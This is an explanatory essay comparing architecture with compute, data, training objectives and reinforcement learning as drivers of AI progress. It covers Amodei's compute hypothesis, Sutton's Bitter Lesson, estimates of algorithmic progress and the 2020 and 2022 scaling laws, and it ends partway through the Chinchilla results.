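# Compute, data, objectives and reinforcement-learning details versus architecture as drivers of AI progress

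## What the claim says and where it comes from

Neural networks, the programs behind almost all recent progress in artificial intelligence, get their abilities from training rather than from rules written by engineers. During training, an automatic procedure uses examples to adjust the numbers in the network until its results improve. Since about 2012, laboratories have put far more computing power and data into training, and researchers have also redesigned the networks themselves. People disagree about how much each change has contributed to progress. Many forecasters and laboratory leaders give nearly all the credit to computing power, training data, the objective used in training and, more recently, the details of reinforcement learning. They think the network's design, called its architecture, matters much less.

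If the view is right, AI progress should be fairly predictable, because it would depend less on unpredictable inventions than on spending on chips, which analysts can project several years ahead.

### The parts of a trained network

A neural network is a chain of simple operations, mostly multiplications and additions, with adjustable multipliers called weights, or parameters. The architecture is the fixed part, meaning which operations the network performs and how they connect. It doesn't include the network's size or the values of its weights.

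Suppose a programmer wants a network that continues cooking recipes. Her training data are 50,000 recipes. Her architecture takes in the last twenty words, turns each into a list of numbers, passes the lists through three layers of weighted sums, and outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary. She also needs an objective function, the quantity that training raises or lowers. She picks the usual one for text, which scores each prediction as −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If "salt" follows "a pinch of", the score is 2 bits when the network gave "salt" a probability of 1/4, and 1 bit when it gave 1/2. The average score is the loss. A learning rule, or optimizer, then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes,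 counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of words processed.

She can change any of these and leave the others alone. If she replaces the recipes with court judgments, the same network trained on the same objective produces legal prose. If she changes the architecture but keeps the recipe data, she still gets recipes, perhaps better ones or with less compute.

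People call this phase pretraining when the body of text is very large and general. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The programmer lets the network write whole recipes, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 if every listed ingredient appears in the method and 0 if not. Training makes the choices that produced rewarded recipes more likely. The objective and the source of the data change between the two phases, while the architecture stays the same.

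The LSTM (long short-term memory network), the best-known kind of recurrent neural network (RNN), is one of two architectures that come up often in this debate. It processes a text one word at a time and carries information from earlier words in a memory of fixed size. At each step, learned gates control how much of that memory to keep and how much to overwrite. Information from the top of a page must survive hundreds of these updates to be used at the bottom.

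Nearly all large language models now use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It replaces this kind of running memory with attention, an operation that compares each word with all the earlier ones and draws information directly from the relevant ones. Attention layers alternate with small two-layer networks that process each position separately. Training can work on a whole passage at once because no position has to wait for the previous one.

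In this vocabulary, a designer specifies the objective, the learning rule and the architecture by hand, and training determines the rest. People who claim that architecture matters little add compute and data to this list and rank architecture near the bottom.

### Amodei's seven factors

The best-known statement of the claim is "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, wrote for his colleagues at OpenAI. It stayed inside the company until the journalist Kevin Roose published its first ten pages in *The Essay That Started the AI Race* (2026). Amodei argued that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from providing "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity" and then shaping it through training in a rich environment. He compared this to making snowflakes by filling a chamber with enough raw material, setting the temperature,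 pressure and humidity correctly, and waiting, rather than assembling them from slivers of ice.

The idea came from experiments on speech recognition at Baidu, which Amodei joined after the image-recognition network AlexNet caught his attention in 2012. He added layers to a recurrent network, trained it for longer, added new data and repeated the data less often, and saw the same steady improvement each time. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw it again in the video game Dota and in robotics. This work shows that the pattern was visible in recurrent networks before anyone had built a large transformer, but none of it was a controlled comparison of architectures.

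Amodei went through his list of factors in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*:

1. Raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and distribution of the data, which has to be broad. Amodei's example was GPT-1, OpenAI's first model in the GPT series, which trained on a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly. GPT-2 trained on web pages linked from the forum Reddit and generalised much better.
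4. How long training runs.
5. An objective function that "can scale to the moon", meaning one that still leaves something to improve however good the model gets. He named predicting text and, for RL, reaching a goal, with rewards either objective (as in mathematics and code) or subjective (as in human ratings).
6. Normalization.
7. Conditioning. He treated this and normalization together, as ways of getting the numerical stability that lets compute flow through the network without trouble.

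Amodei said that "all the cleverness, all the techniques" beyond these factors matter little. He told Patel that he still holds the hypothesis and that RL now scales in the same way as pretraining. Speaking to the Financial Times in 2026, he again said that the big blob of compute has a long way to go, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow" for AI scaling*.

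The seven entries are not all independent. For a network of a given size, training longer means using more compute, and it requires either more data or more passes over the same data. The first, second and fourth entries (compute, amount of data and training time) therefore describe about two separate quantities.

Normalization and conditioning, however, are partly architecture. If every layer in a 100-layer network shrinks the signal by a tenth, only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the signal, about 0.00003, remains at the end, and the early layers receive almost no usable training signal. If every layer enlarges the signal by a tenth, it grows nearly 14,000-fold and the arithmetic breaks down. Normalization prevents both problems by rescaling the numbers between layers. It is a fixed operation in a fixed place in the network, so it counts as architecture. Conditioning describes how evenly the loss responds to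 changes in different weights. When the response is very uneven, a step that suits one weight is far too large for another. A designer can improve conditioning through the architecture, the starting values of the weights or the choice of optimizer.

Amodei's earlier account gave architecture an even clearer place. In Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), he named the number of parameters, compute, the quantity and quality of data, and the loss function as the core factors. He then added conditioning, a last factor he had forgotten, and "symmetries", by which he meant that an architecture has to respect the structure of its subject matter. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Without the right symmetries,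 he said, a network fails or is very inefficient. He said there could as well be five or nine factors as seven. But symmetries had dropped out of the list by 2026, and a reader who knows only the later version will think Amodei was more hostile to architecture than he was.

The document's date is also slightly uncertain. Roose puts it in 2017, before GPT-1. Amodei said in 2026 that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and in 2023 he could not remember whether he wrote it before or after the transformer paper appeared. If he wrote it before, he stated the hypothesis without knowing the architecture it would later be applied to, which would count somewhat in the hypothesis's favour.

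In the 2023 interview, Patel pressed Amodei on this. He suggested that a scaled-up LSTM would not have produced Claude 2, Anthropic's model of that year, and asked whether Amodei was using the word "scaling" to hide an algorithmic advance. Amodei answered that an LSTM has a structural weakness because it cannot attend over its whole context, which cuts the network off from the distant past. He largely accepted Patel's rewording, that better architectures remove artificial hindrances but add no power of their own.

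This answer has some force, but if every architectural success counts as the removal of a hindrance, no success could count as evidence against the hypothesis. To be testable, the claim needs a list, drawn up in advance, of what counts as a hindrance. It also has to predict that further redesign will bring little improvement once these hindrances are gone.

### Betker on data and Branwen on scale

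James Betker made a blunter version of the claim after almost a year of training image generators at OpenAI. In *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, Betker (2023) reported that models trained on the same data end up behaving the same way, provided they have "enough weights and training time". Large convolutional generators produced the same images as transformer generators. Models that produce an image piece by piece matched diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine the whole picture in steps. He concluded that the dataset alone determines a model's behaviour, and that architecture, settings and optimizer are only means of delivering compute efficiently. People often date the post to 2024, probably because the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted it in April of that year.

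Betker gave no measurements, and his observation doesn't fully support his conclusion. He compared only designs that other researchers had already selected because they train well, so the comparison provides no evidence about designs that were discarded earlier. He was also describing the end result of training, but progress depends on how much compute it takes to get there as well. If two architectures reach the same result and one needs ten times the compute, a laboratory with a fixed budget will get a better model by using the more efficient one. Betker concedes this point when he refers to efficient delivery.

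Gwern Branwen (2020) wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. This jump in ability came with very little change to the design, which Branwen called a "magnificently obsolete architecture from early 2018".

He distinguished two hypotheses. The strong one is that once researchers find a scalable architecture, such as attention or convolutions, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way of doing well on all the data. The weak one, which he attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is that each component of intelligence can scale, but people must still invent the components one by one, roughly matching those of a mammalian brain. People who cite the strong hypothesis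 tend to leave out its condition that a scalable architecture must be found first.

Branwen also explained why such a simple recipe might be enough. A program with no knowledge of text needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and people doing the same task reach about 0.7. Most of what we would call understanding accounts for only the last fractions of a bit. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A network trained to keep lowering its loss therefore has to learn increasingly subtle regularities, and nobody needs to build in grammar or logic by hand.

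Branwen admits that this argument had never convinced him on its own. It shows that a perfect predictor would have to understand its text, but not that training would ever get close to one. The necessary data might exceed all the text in existence, or the architecture might stop improving early. He answered this worry with GPT-3, which kept improving at a price a company could pay. That settles the worry for transformers up to that size. For other designs he offered only the opinion that "Even RNNs probably would've worked", because the advantage of transformers seemed to be mostly efficiency. He added that large RNNs cost much more to train and are harder to spread over many machines.

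One piece of the essay's evidence comes from DeepMind, where Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues found that networks trained by RL on a series of related tasks began to learn how to learn, whichever architecture they had. But Botvinick's description assumes a system with memory, and whether a network has memory depends on its architecture.

### Three readings

The slogan that architecture doesn't matter can mean at least three things.

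1. Any architecture would do, given enough compute, data and training on a good objective.
2. A good enough architecture is necessary, but past that threshold further changes add little.
3. At today's margin, effort spent on the other factors pays more than effort spent on architecture.

Betker's wording and Branwen's remark about RNNs both fit the any-architecture reading, although Branwen's strong hypothesis is a threshold claim. Amodei also holds the threshold view. He told Patel in 2023 that if scaling ever stopped working, one reason could be that the architecture wasn't quite right.

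The any-architecture reading has some support in theory, because a network with only two layers can approximate practically any mathematical function if it is wide enough. Beren Millidge's *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) explains that this helps little in practice because such a network is extremely inefficient at representing anything with layers of structure. An architecture would refute the reading if it levelled off at poor performance however much compute and data it got, or if its handicap kept growing with scale. A constant handicap would not refute it, because a design that needs ten times the compute at every scale can catch up with ten times the compute. But if a design needs ten times the compute at one scale, a hundred times at the next and a thousand times after that, "given enough of the rest" soon means more computers than anyone could build.

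Millidge specifies in advance what an architecture needs under the threshold reading, which Amodei does not do when he talks of hindrances. An architecture must keep its signals and training updates at a steady size as it grows deeper and wider. It must also be expressive enough for the data while building in few assumptions about them, because assumptions that help a small network hold back a large one. (Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, made that last point famous in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".) Millidge suspects that the transformer may be the first of a class of general designs for sequences that train well in parallel. He presents all this as tacit knowledge from training models and says that many of the details are not well understood in theory.

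Two kinds of result could refute the threshold reading. There is no threshold if designs that fail Millidge's tests still keep up with transformers. And if one design that passes performs far better than the others that pass, then "further changes add little" is false. A defender can always reply to the second result that the threshold was higher than people had thought. That reply is perhaps fair once, but using it repeatedly amounts to giving up the claim.

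The margin reading compares the returns on effort put into architecture with the returns on effort put into the other factors. Whether it is true can depend on the date and on who is spending, so it may have been false in 2016 and true ten years later. Amodei leaned toward this reading in 2023 when he said that another invention on the scale of the transformer was possible but would probably not speed up an already steep trajectory by much. To refute it, one would have to show that the same money and researchers' time yield more if spent on architecture.

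The margin reading doesn't follow from the any-architecture reading. Even if every design would eventually reach the same result, a company about to spend a billion dollars on a training run should badly want a new design that cuts its compute bill tenfold. The margin reading would also hold if good new architectures were valuable but extremely hard to find.

A thought experiment separates the three. A modern laboratory uses its own text, computers and next-word objective to train a language network that a research group could have built in 2012. The network is a two-layer LSTM with tens of millions of weights and none of the later techniques for stabilizing training. At its original size, it would soon reach its capacity and stop improving. This proves nothing about architecture, which by definition excludes size, so the laboratory has to make the network several thousand times larger.

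The design begins to matter here because an LSTM must finish each word before starting the next. The work on any one passage stays sequential however many chips the laboratory owns, so an LSTM might take years to perform the operations that a transformer performs in months. "Today's compute" can mean the same number of operations or the same machines for the same time, and the LSTM does worse on the second measure. If the laboratory also makes the network much deeper, it will run into the shrinking and exploding signals described above.

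Suppose the laboratory trains the giant LSTM with the full number of operations. If the LSTM matches a transformer, the any-architecture reading is right and the threshold reading is probably wrong. If it needs a constant factor more compute to match the transformer, the any-architecture reading still holds, but the transformer is still useful, and its advantage may equal years of hardware progress. If the gap widens with scale, only the threshold reading holds. Amodei expects something close to this last case. He told Patel in 2023 that with an LSTM "the slope would be different", though he allowed that one might get there anyway.

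The laboratory could then repair the old network by adding normalization, shortcuts that carry signals past each layer, and a modern optimizer, one at a time. If the repaired LSTM matched the transformer, those repairs would be enough to cross the threshold, and attention would be one of several ways to cross it. None of these outcomes would be direct evidence about the margin reading, because laboratories today already have the transformer and are deciding whether to spend their next hundred million dollars on chips, data, RL or a search for something better.

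## How the contribution of each factor is measured

Better architectures, cleaner data and more compute can all lower the loss, so researchers need a common unit to compare their contributions. They usually use compute. If a new design needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the loss that an older one reaches with 10²¹, switching to it is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, and the design has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

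### Compute-equivalent gain

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from replacing an old training method A with a new one A′ as a function of compute, f(C). A "method" here includes architecture, optimizer and other settings, but not the amount of compute. A′ with compute C/f(C) performs exactly as well as A with compute C. A published figure such as "3×" is the value of f at one compute budget, and it can be applied to other budgets only if f is constant.

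Whether it is flat depends on the two methods' scaling laws, the curves that researchers fit to training runs of different sizes. They first subtract the irreducible loss, which no method can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining, reducible loss tends to fall as a power of compute:

- old method: a · C^(−α)
- new method: b · C^(−β)

The scaling exponents α and β say how fast each loss falls, and a and b set the height of each curve. To find the gain, give the new method C/f and make the two losses equal:

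a · C^(−α) = b · (C/f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every compute budget, so the improvement is scale-invariant. For instance, when both exponents are 0.10, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 6.7% has the same effect as doubling compute at any budget. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute and the improvement is scale-dependent.

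Suppose the old method has an exponent of 0.08, the new one has 0.10, and both reach the same loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The formula becomes f(C) = (C/10¹⁶)^0.2, so the gain is 10 at 10²¹ FLOP and 100 at 10²⁶. Below 10¹⁶ the new method is worse. At 10¹⁵ it needs about 1.6 times as much compute, so a laboratory that tested it only at that size would reject it.

The gain also depends on whether C is the old method's compute budget or the new one's. The tenfold gain at 10²¹ FLOP means that the new method can match an old run of that size with a tenth of the compute. If a laboratory instead uses 10²¹ FLOP on the new method, the old method would need nearly 18 times as much to match the result. If the old method levels off at a higher loss than the new method reaches, it cannot catch up at any budget, and the gain is undefined.

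### Estimates from past models

Training a 2012 design on a 2026 budget would be extremely expensive, so most published figures come from models that people had already trained for other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on two sets of Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. For about 231 of them they knew the loss, the publication date, the number of weights and the amount of training data. They fitted a scaling law of this form:

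L = A/(N · e^(gY))^α + B/(D · e^(hY))^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data and Y is the number of years since a starting date. The two exponential terms increase the effect of each weight and each word of data over time. If h is 0.35, one word of training text has the same effect after two years as about two words had at the start. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so g and h together determine how fast the compute needed to reach a given loss falls.

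Ho and his co-authors compared about 90 versions of this formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. In their preferred version, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

The best-known figure from this work is a total gain of 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues counted it from 2014, the date of their earliest model with known compute, though later writers usually attach it to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset. They call the figure a naive extrapolation and say they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a logarithmic scale, a little under two-thirds of the combined growth came from more compute.

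Dividing up the fall in loss is harder, because each change's share depends on which comes first. Suppose that, in the example above, a laboratory moves from the old method at 10²¹ FLOP to the new one at 10²⁶, which lowers the reducible loss by 0.6 powers of ten. If it adds the compute first, the switch in method accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6, or a third. If it switches methods first, the switch accounts for 0.1, or a sixth. Ho's team used Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders and would attribute a quarter of the fall to the switch here. In their data, scaling accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

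Their preferred formula also assumes that methods improve steadily over time and that the improvement helps equally at every scale. Versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted the data nearly as well. So a steady stream of inventions fits the historical record about as well as a few inventions whose benefit grew with compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this way of measuring algorithmic progress to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot explain by capital and labour and therefore attribute to productivity. The usual model in AI is that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute, so algorithmic quality A is capability divided by T. The paper also considers an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If A and T both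 rise from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000 under either formula, so past data would fit both. But if T then stays at 100 while A rises to 1,000, the usual model predicts another tenfold improvement and the alternative predicts none.

### Later estimates and the problem of selection

Estimates of algorithmic progress are higher when they are based on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, than when they are based on text loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. The estimate also depends on how much capability extra compute adds when the training recipe stays fixed, and there was enough data to measure this for only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The paper's central estimate is that the compute needed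 for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The factor is 4 or 5 based on two of the Llama generations and 20 based on the third. The central estimate rises to 9 when the analysis follows the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, including their post-training. For each of a series of capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to their compute over time. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average falls about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with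 an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The two studies measure different things, so the jump from 2.7 to 60 doesn't mean that progress has sped up that much. MIRI measures catch-up, or how quickly the resources needed to reproduce an existing capability fall. Followers know that the capability is achievable and can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation), but neither advantage helps the leader go further.

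Estimates from threshold methods like this one also depend heavily on the capability level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a halving time of 7.7 months for image classifiers with 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for those with 88%. MIRI's lines range from a twofold fall a year at one capability level to a 30,000-fold fall at another. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the result depended on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author removed both and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the average, and the commenter withdrew that objection. I would put more weight on the median than on either average, though even the median includes models that do well partly because their developers trained for the benchmarks.

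All these estimates assume that the quality of a laboratory's methods is unrelated to how much data and compute it uses. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories try their methods in small runs before deciding how much to spend. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulation, where true progress was 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (−0.5).

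Whitfill can't say for certain which case is real, but controlled experiments offer a clue. In these experiments, where methods stay fixed and selection can't occur, the scaling exponent for data is about 0.37. The 2024 regression estimated it at about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means the regression overstates the annual growth rate about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, but Ho's team had attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data.

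If the growth rate behind the whole estimate were nine times too high, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about 3-fold, whereas a ninefold error in the total would reduce it only to 2,400-fold. The 3-fold figure is probably too low, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from an LSTM to a modern transformer even in very small models. Still, Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review for Epoch AI, the research institute where he works. His best guess, with post-training included, is a tenfold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

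### Four ways to go wrong

Multiplying the gains from separate changes can overstate their combined gain. Gundlach's team removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured the effect of each removal. Multiplying the components' gains, along with the gain from replacing the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. For four changes made to the transformer after 2017, the prediction was 3.55-fold and the measurement 1.33-fold. The team attributes the gap to the components being suited to one another. Similarly, a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of the gap is uncertain, because reading the measured gains off individual training curves instead of fitted lines changes 7.9 to 5.9 and 1.33 to 2.7.

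The measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. If a series of modern transformers keeps the same design while training budgets grow about fourfold a year, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformers' compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Their gain over a plain transformer stays at 2×, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero. The gain over the LSTM grows only because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets rise. A forecaster who projects the 63% growth into a period when budgets stop growing will therefore overestimate future gains.

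*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives two examples of how the same gain can be counted twice. In the first, a company uses 60% of the theoretical speed of its chips. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back up to 60%. They may record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, but anyone who multiplies that by the growth in the number of chips counts the same gain twice. In the second, the company buys chips that can do arithmetic faster at lower precision, and its engineers adapt the training to use this. The saving can be counted both as better hardware and as better software.

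Byrnes suspects that this explains part of Amodei's 2025 estimate that such improvements are worth about 4× a year. He admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. But published figures cited by one of his commenters fit the first example. From 2019 to 2025, large training runs used 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, with no steady rise, although engineers worked on the problem throughout.

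Researchers count whatever compute doesn't explain as "algorithmic progress", including gains from better data. Ho's team said in 2024 that their model could not separate algorithms from data. The problem is probably worse for estimates that use benchmarks, because developers can choose training text that resembles the test questions, while better training text helps less in predicting a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can have a very large effect. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate excludes distilled models and MIRI's includes them, but developers often don't disclose which of their models are distilled.

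### From GPT-2 to nanochat

A small example shows how much the bookkeeping matters. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. Seven years later Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, could match it on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests with nanochat, a small model that costs $73 to train. Byrnes splits this roughly 600-fold fall into four factors:

| Factor | Byrnes's guess | What it covers |
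|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 6× | More arithmetic per dollar |
| Learning algorithm | 5× | Architecture, optimizer and settings |
| Optimization | 2.5× | Running the same training faster on the chips |
| Data | 8× | Selected educational pages in place of pages linked from Reddit |

Only the hardware factor is based on an outside estimate, a 30% improvement in price-performance each year. Byrnes chose the other factors so that they would all multiply to the required total, and he offers the split as a plausibility check, not a measurement.

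The same guesses support three different figures for algorithmic progress. Excluding only the fall in hardware prices leaves 100×. Counting FLOP instead of dollars leaves 40×, because running the same arithmetic faster lowers its price but not the number of FLOP. Also excluding the contribution of data leaves 5×. Some of that comes from the optimizer, so architecture's share is even smaller.

### Architecture or compute?

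Some inventions fit under more than one heading. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of the transformer's small two-layer networks with many alternatives, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight for each word, plus one that is always on. The network can therefore have far more weights without doing more arithmetic per word. The usual definition counts this as architecture, but a believer in scale could call it an efficient way of making the network bigger.

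Whether mixture-of-experts counts as scale makes a large difference to the total for algorithmic improvements. Gundlach's team use a 2× gain for mixture-of-experts, taken from earlier studies, and Byrnes raises it to 3× to allow for DeepSeek's refinements. He estimates that all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data, gave a combined gain of at most about 10×. Counting mixture-of-experts as scale leaves only about 3× for all the other improvements over those eight years.

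Two kinds of invention have made attention more efficient. FlashAttention computes exactly the same result as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of the chip's memory, which made some training runs up to three times faster. The number of operations stays the same, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1, and the benefit appears as more compute per dollar. Multi-query attention and its successors change the network so that it stores less information about earlier words, which makes long passages practical. The first version performed slightly worse than ordinary attention on passages of the same length, so a test on short passages would show a loss. Gundlach's experiments used passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and would have missed most of the benefit.

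Residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past each layer, are harder to classify. They make very deep networks trainable while adding no weights and almost no arithmetic. Like normalization, they are part of the architecture, but Amodei could classify them as conditioning and count their success as support for his hypothesis. They may not have a meaningful compute-equivalent gain either, because a very deep network without them can get stuck at a loss that no amount of extra compute will lower.

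The position of normalization is similarly hard to classify. Moving it from after each transformer block to before it gave a 1.87× gain in Gundlach's tests, the largest from any single component they changed within the transformer. Most of these disputes disappear if analysts keep to the ordinary definition of architecture and credit compute only when the same operations run faster or in greater number. Mixture-of-experts, multi-query attention, residual connections and the placement of normalization then count as architecture, and FlashAttention counts as compute. Counting the first four as compute instead can make architecture look unimportant without any new experimental evidence.

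## The argument from compute

The classic case for relying on compute comes from the history of AI, not from measurements. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, "by a large margin". His argument has three premises:

1. The price of computation falls exponentially for decades.
2. Two general methods, search (trying out many possible moves and their consequences) and learning, keep improving as they get more compute.
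3. Human knowledge built into a system helps at first, but later the system stops improving and the knowledge gets in the way.

If all three hold, a researcher who builds in knowledge will be ahead for a few years and then lose to someone with a simpler method and more computers.

### Testing the premises

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, even faster than the first premise requires. That rate compounds to roughly a million-fold in ten years, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate that Moore's law contributes only 32-fold over the same period. Companies made up most of the difference by buying more chips and running them longer. The recent past therefore fits Sutton's argument, but largely for a reason he didn't give, and budgets can't grow this fast for decades.

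Chess is Sutton's first case for search. In 1997 a program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very deeply on special hardware, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. But he notes that learning played little part in that program. Its engineers had to write the rules for judging a position themselves, with advice from strong players, so the program used human knowledge too. The match showed that knowledge combined with massive search beats knowledge with little search.

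Go took another 20 years and fits the argument better, because programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. Still, both games have exact rules that a computer can apply millions of times with very little computation, and every game has a clear result. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern but asks how many problems are like this and what researchers should do about the rest. A defender of Sutton can point to speech recognition, where there is no game to simulate, but learning there needed huge collections of recordings, which compute alone can't produce. Outside games, the second premise holds only as long as the supply of data keeps up.

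Speech recognition also shows how long "the long run" can be. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. The winners used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states, each depending only on the one before it. Deep learning, which assumes less, later replaced them. Sutton draws the same lesson from both changes. But hidden Markov models were useful for decades even though their assumption about speech is false. A team that has to deliver a product in three years can therefore agree with Sutton's essay and still build its knowledge of the problem into the system.

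Vision is the hardest case for the third premise. Researchers gave up methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but Sutton says the networks that replaced those methods still use convolution and certain invariances. Convolution builds in human knowledge about a symmetry of pictures, yet Sutton lists symmetries among the things designers shouldn't build in.

Millidge explains the exception by saying that convolution, though a strong assumption, matches the physical processes that produce images and sound. Convolution is much rarer in language, which has no such structure. Even the transformer makes an assumption of this kind, since nearly all current models mark each word's position in a way that tends to weaken the links between distant words. Millidge thinks this works because such links do weaken in real text.

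So the third premise is too strong. A safer version is that only false assumptions eventually hold a system back. It gives designers less guidance, because nobody knows beforehand which assumptions are true enough to keep.

Sutton also chose four successes. He doesn't count general methods that failed despite plenty of compute, so we can't learn from the essay how often general methods win. His real target is hand-coded knowledge about the world, which is not the same as architecture. The transformer contains little such knowledge and makes good use of parallel hardware, so anyone who believed Sutton's argument in 2016 would have had good reason to look for an architecture like it.

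### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Sutton could say that learning improves with compute, but not by how much. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this at OpenAI, with Amodei among the authors. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and fitted three power laws to the loss:

- model size: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
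- data: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- compute: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

N excludes the embeddings (the weights that turn words into lists of numbers), and D is in tokens. C is compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, assuming it is divided well between model size and data. Each law applies when nothing else limits the model. Doubling the number of weights lowers the loss by 5%, and doubling the compute lowers it by a little over 3%. These gains are small, but the trends continued over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of stopping.

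The shape of the network had very little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Both networks perform the same operations and differ only in the number and width of their layers, so this is weaker evidence against the importance of architecture than it sounds. When Kaplan's team changed the operations by training LSTMs, the LSTMs matched the transformers early in a passage but fell behind later.

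A laboratory with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data, since training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that N should grow with compute C as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With a hundred times the compute, a laboratory would make its model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this looks odd at first, because the loss falls faster with data than with model size. But a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

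The industry did roughly that. After GPT-3, the largest models tripled in size to 530 billion weights, while their training data stayed at around 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers at DeepMind and found that this was a mistake. They fitted a single formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

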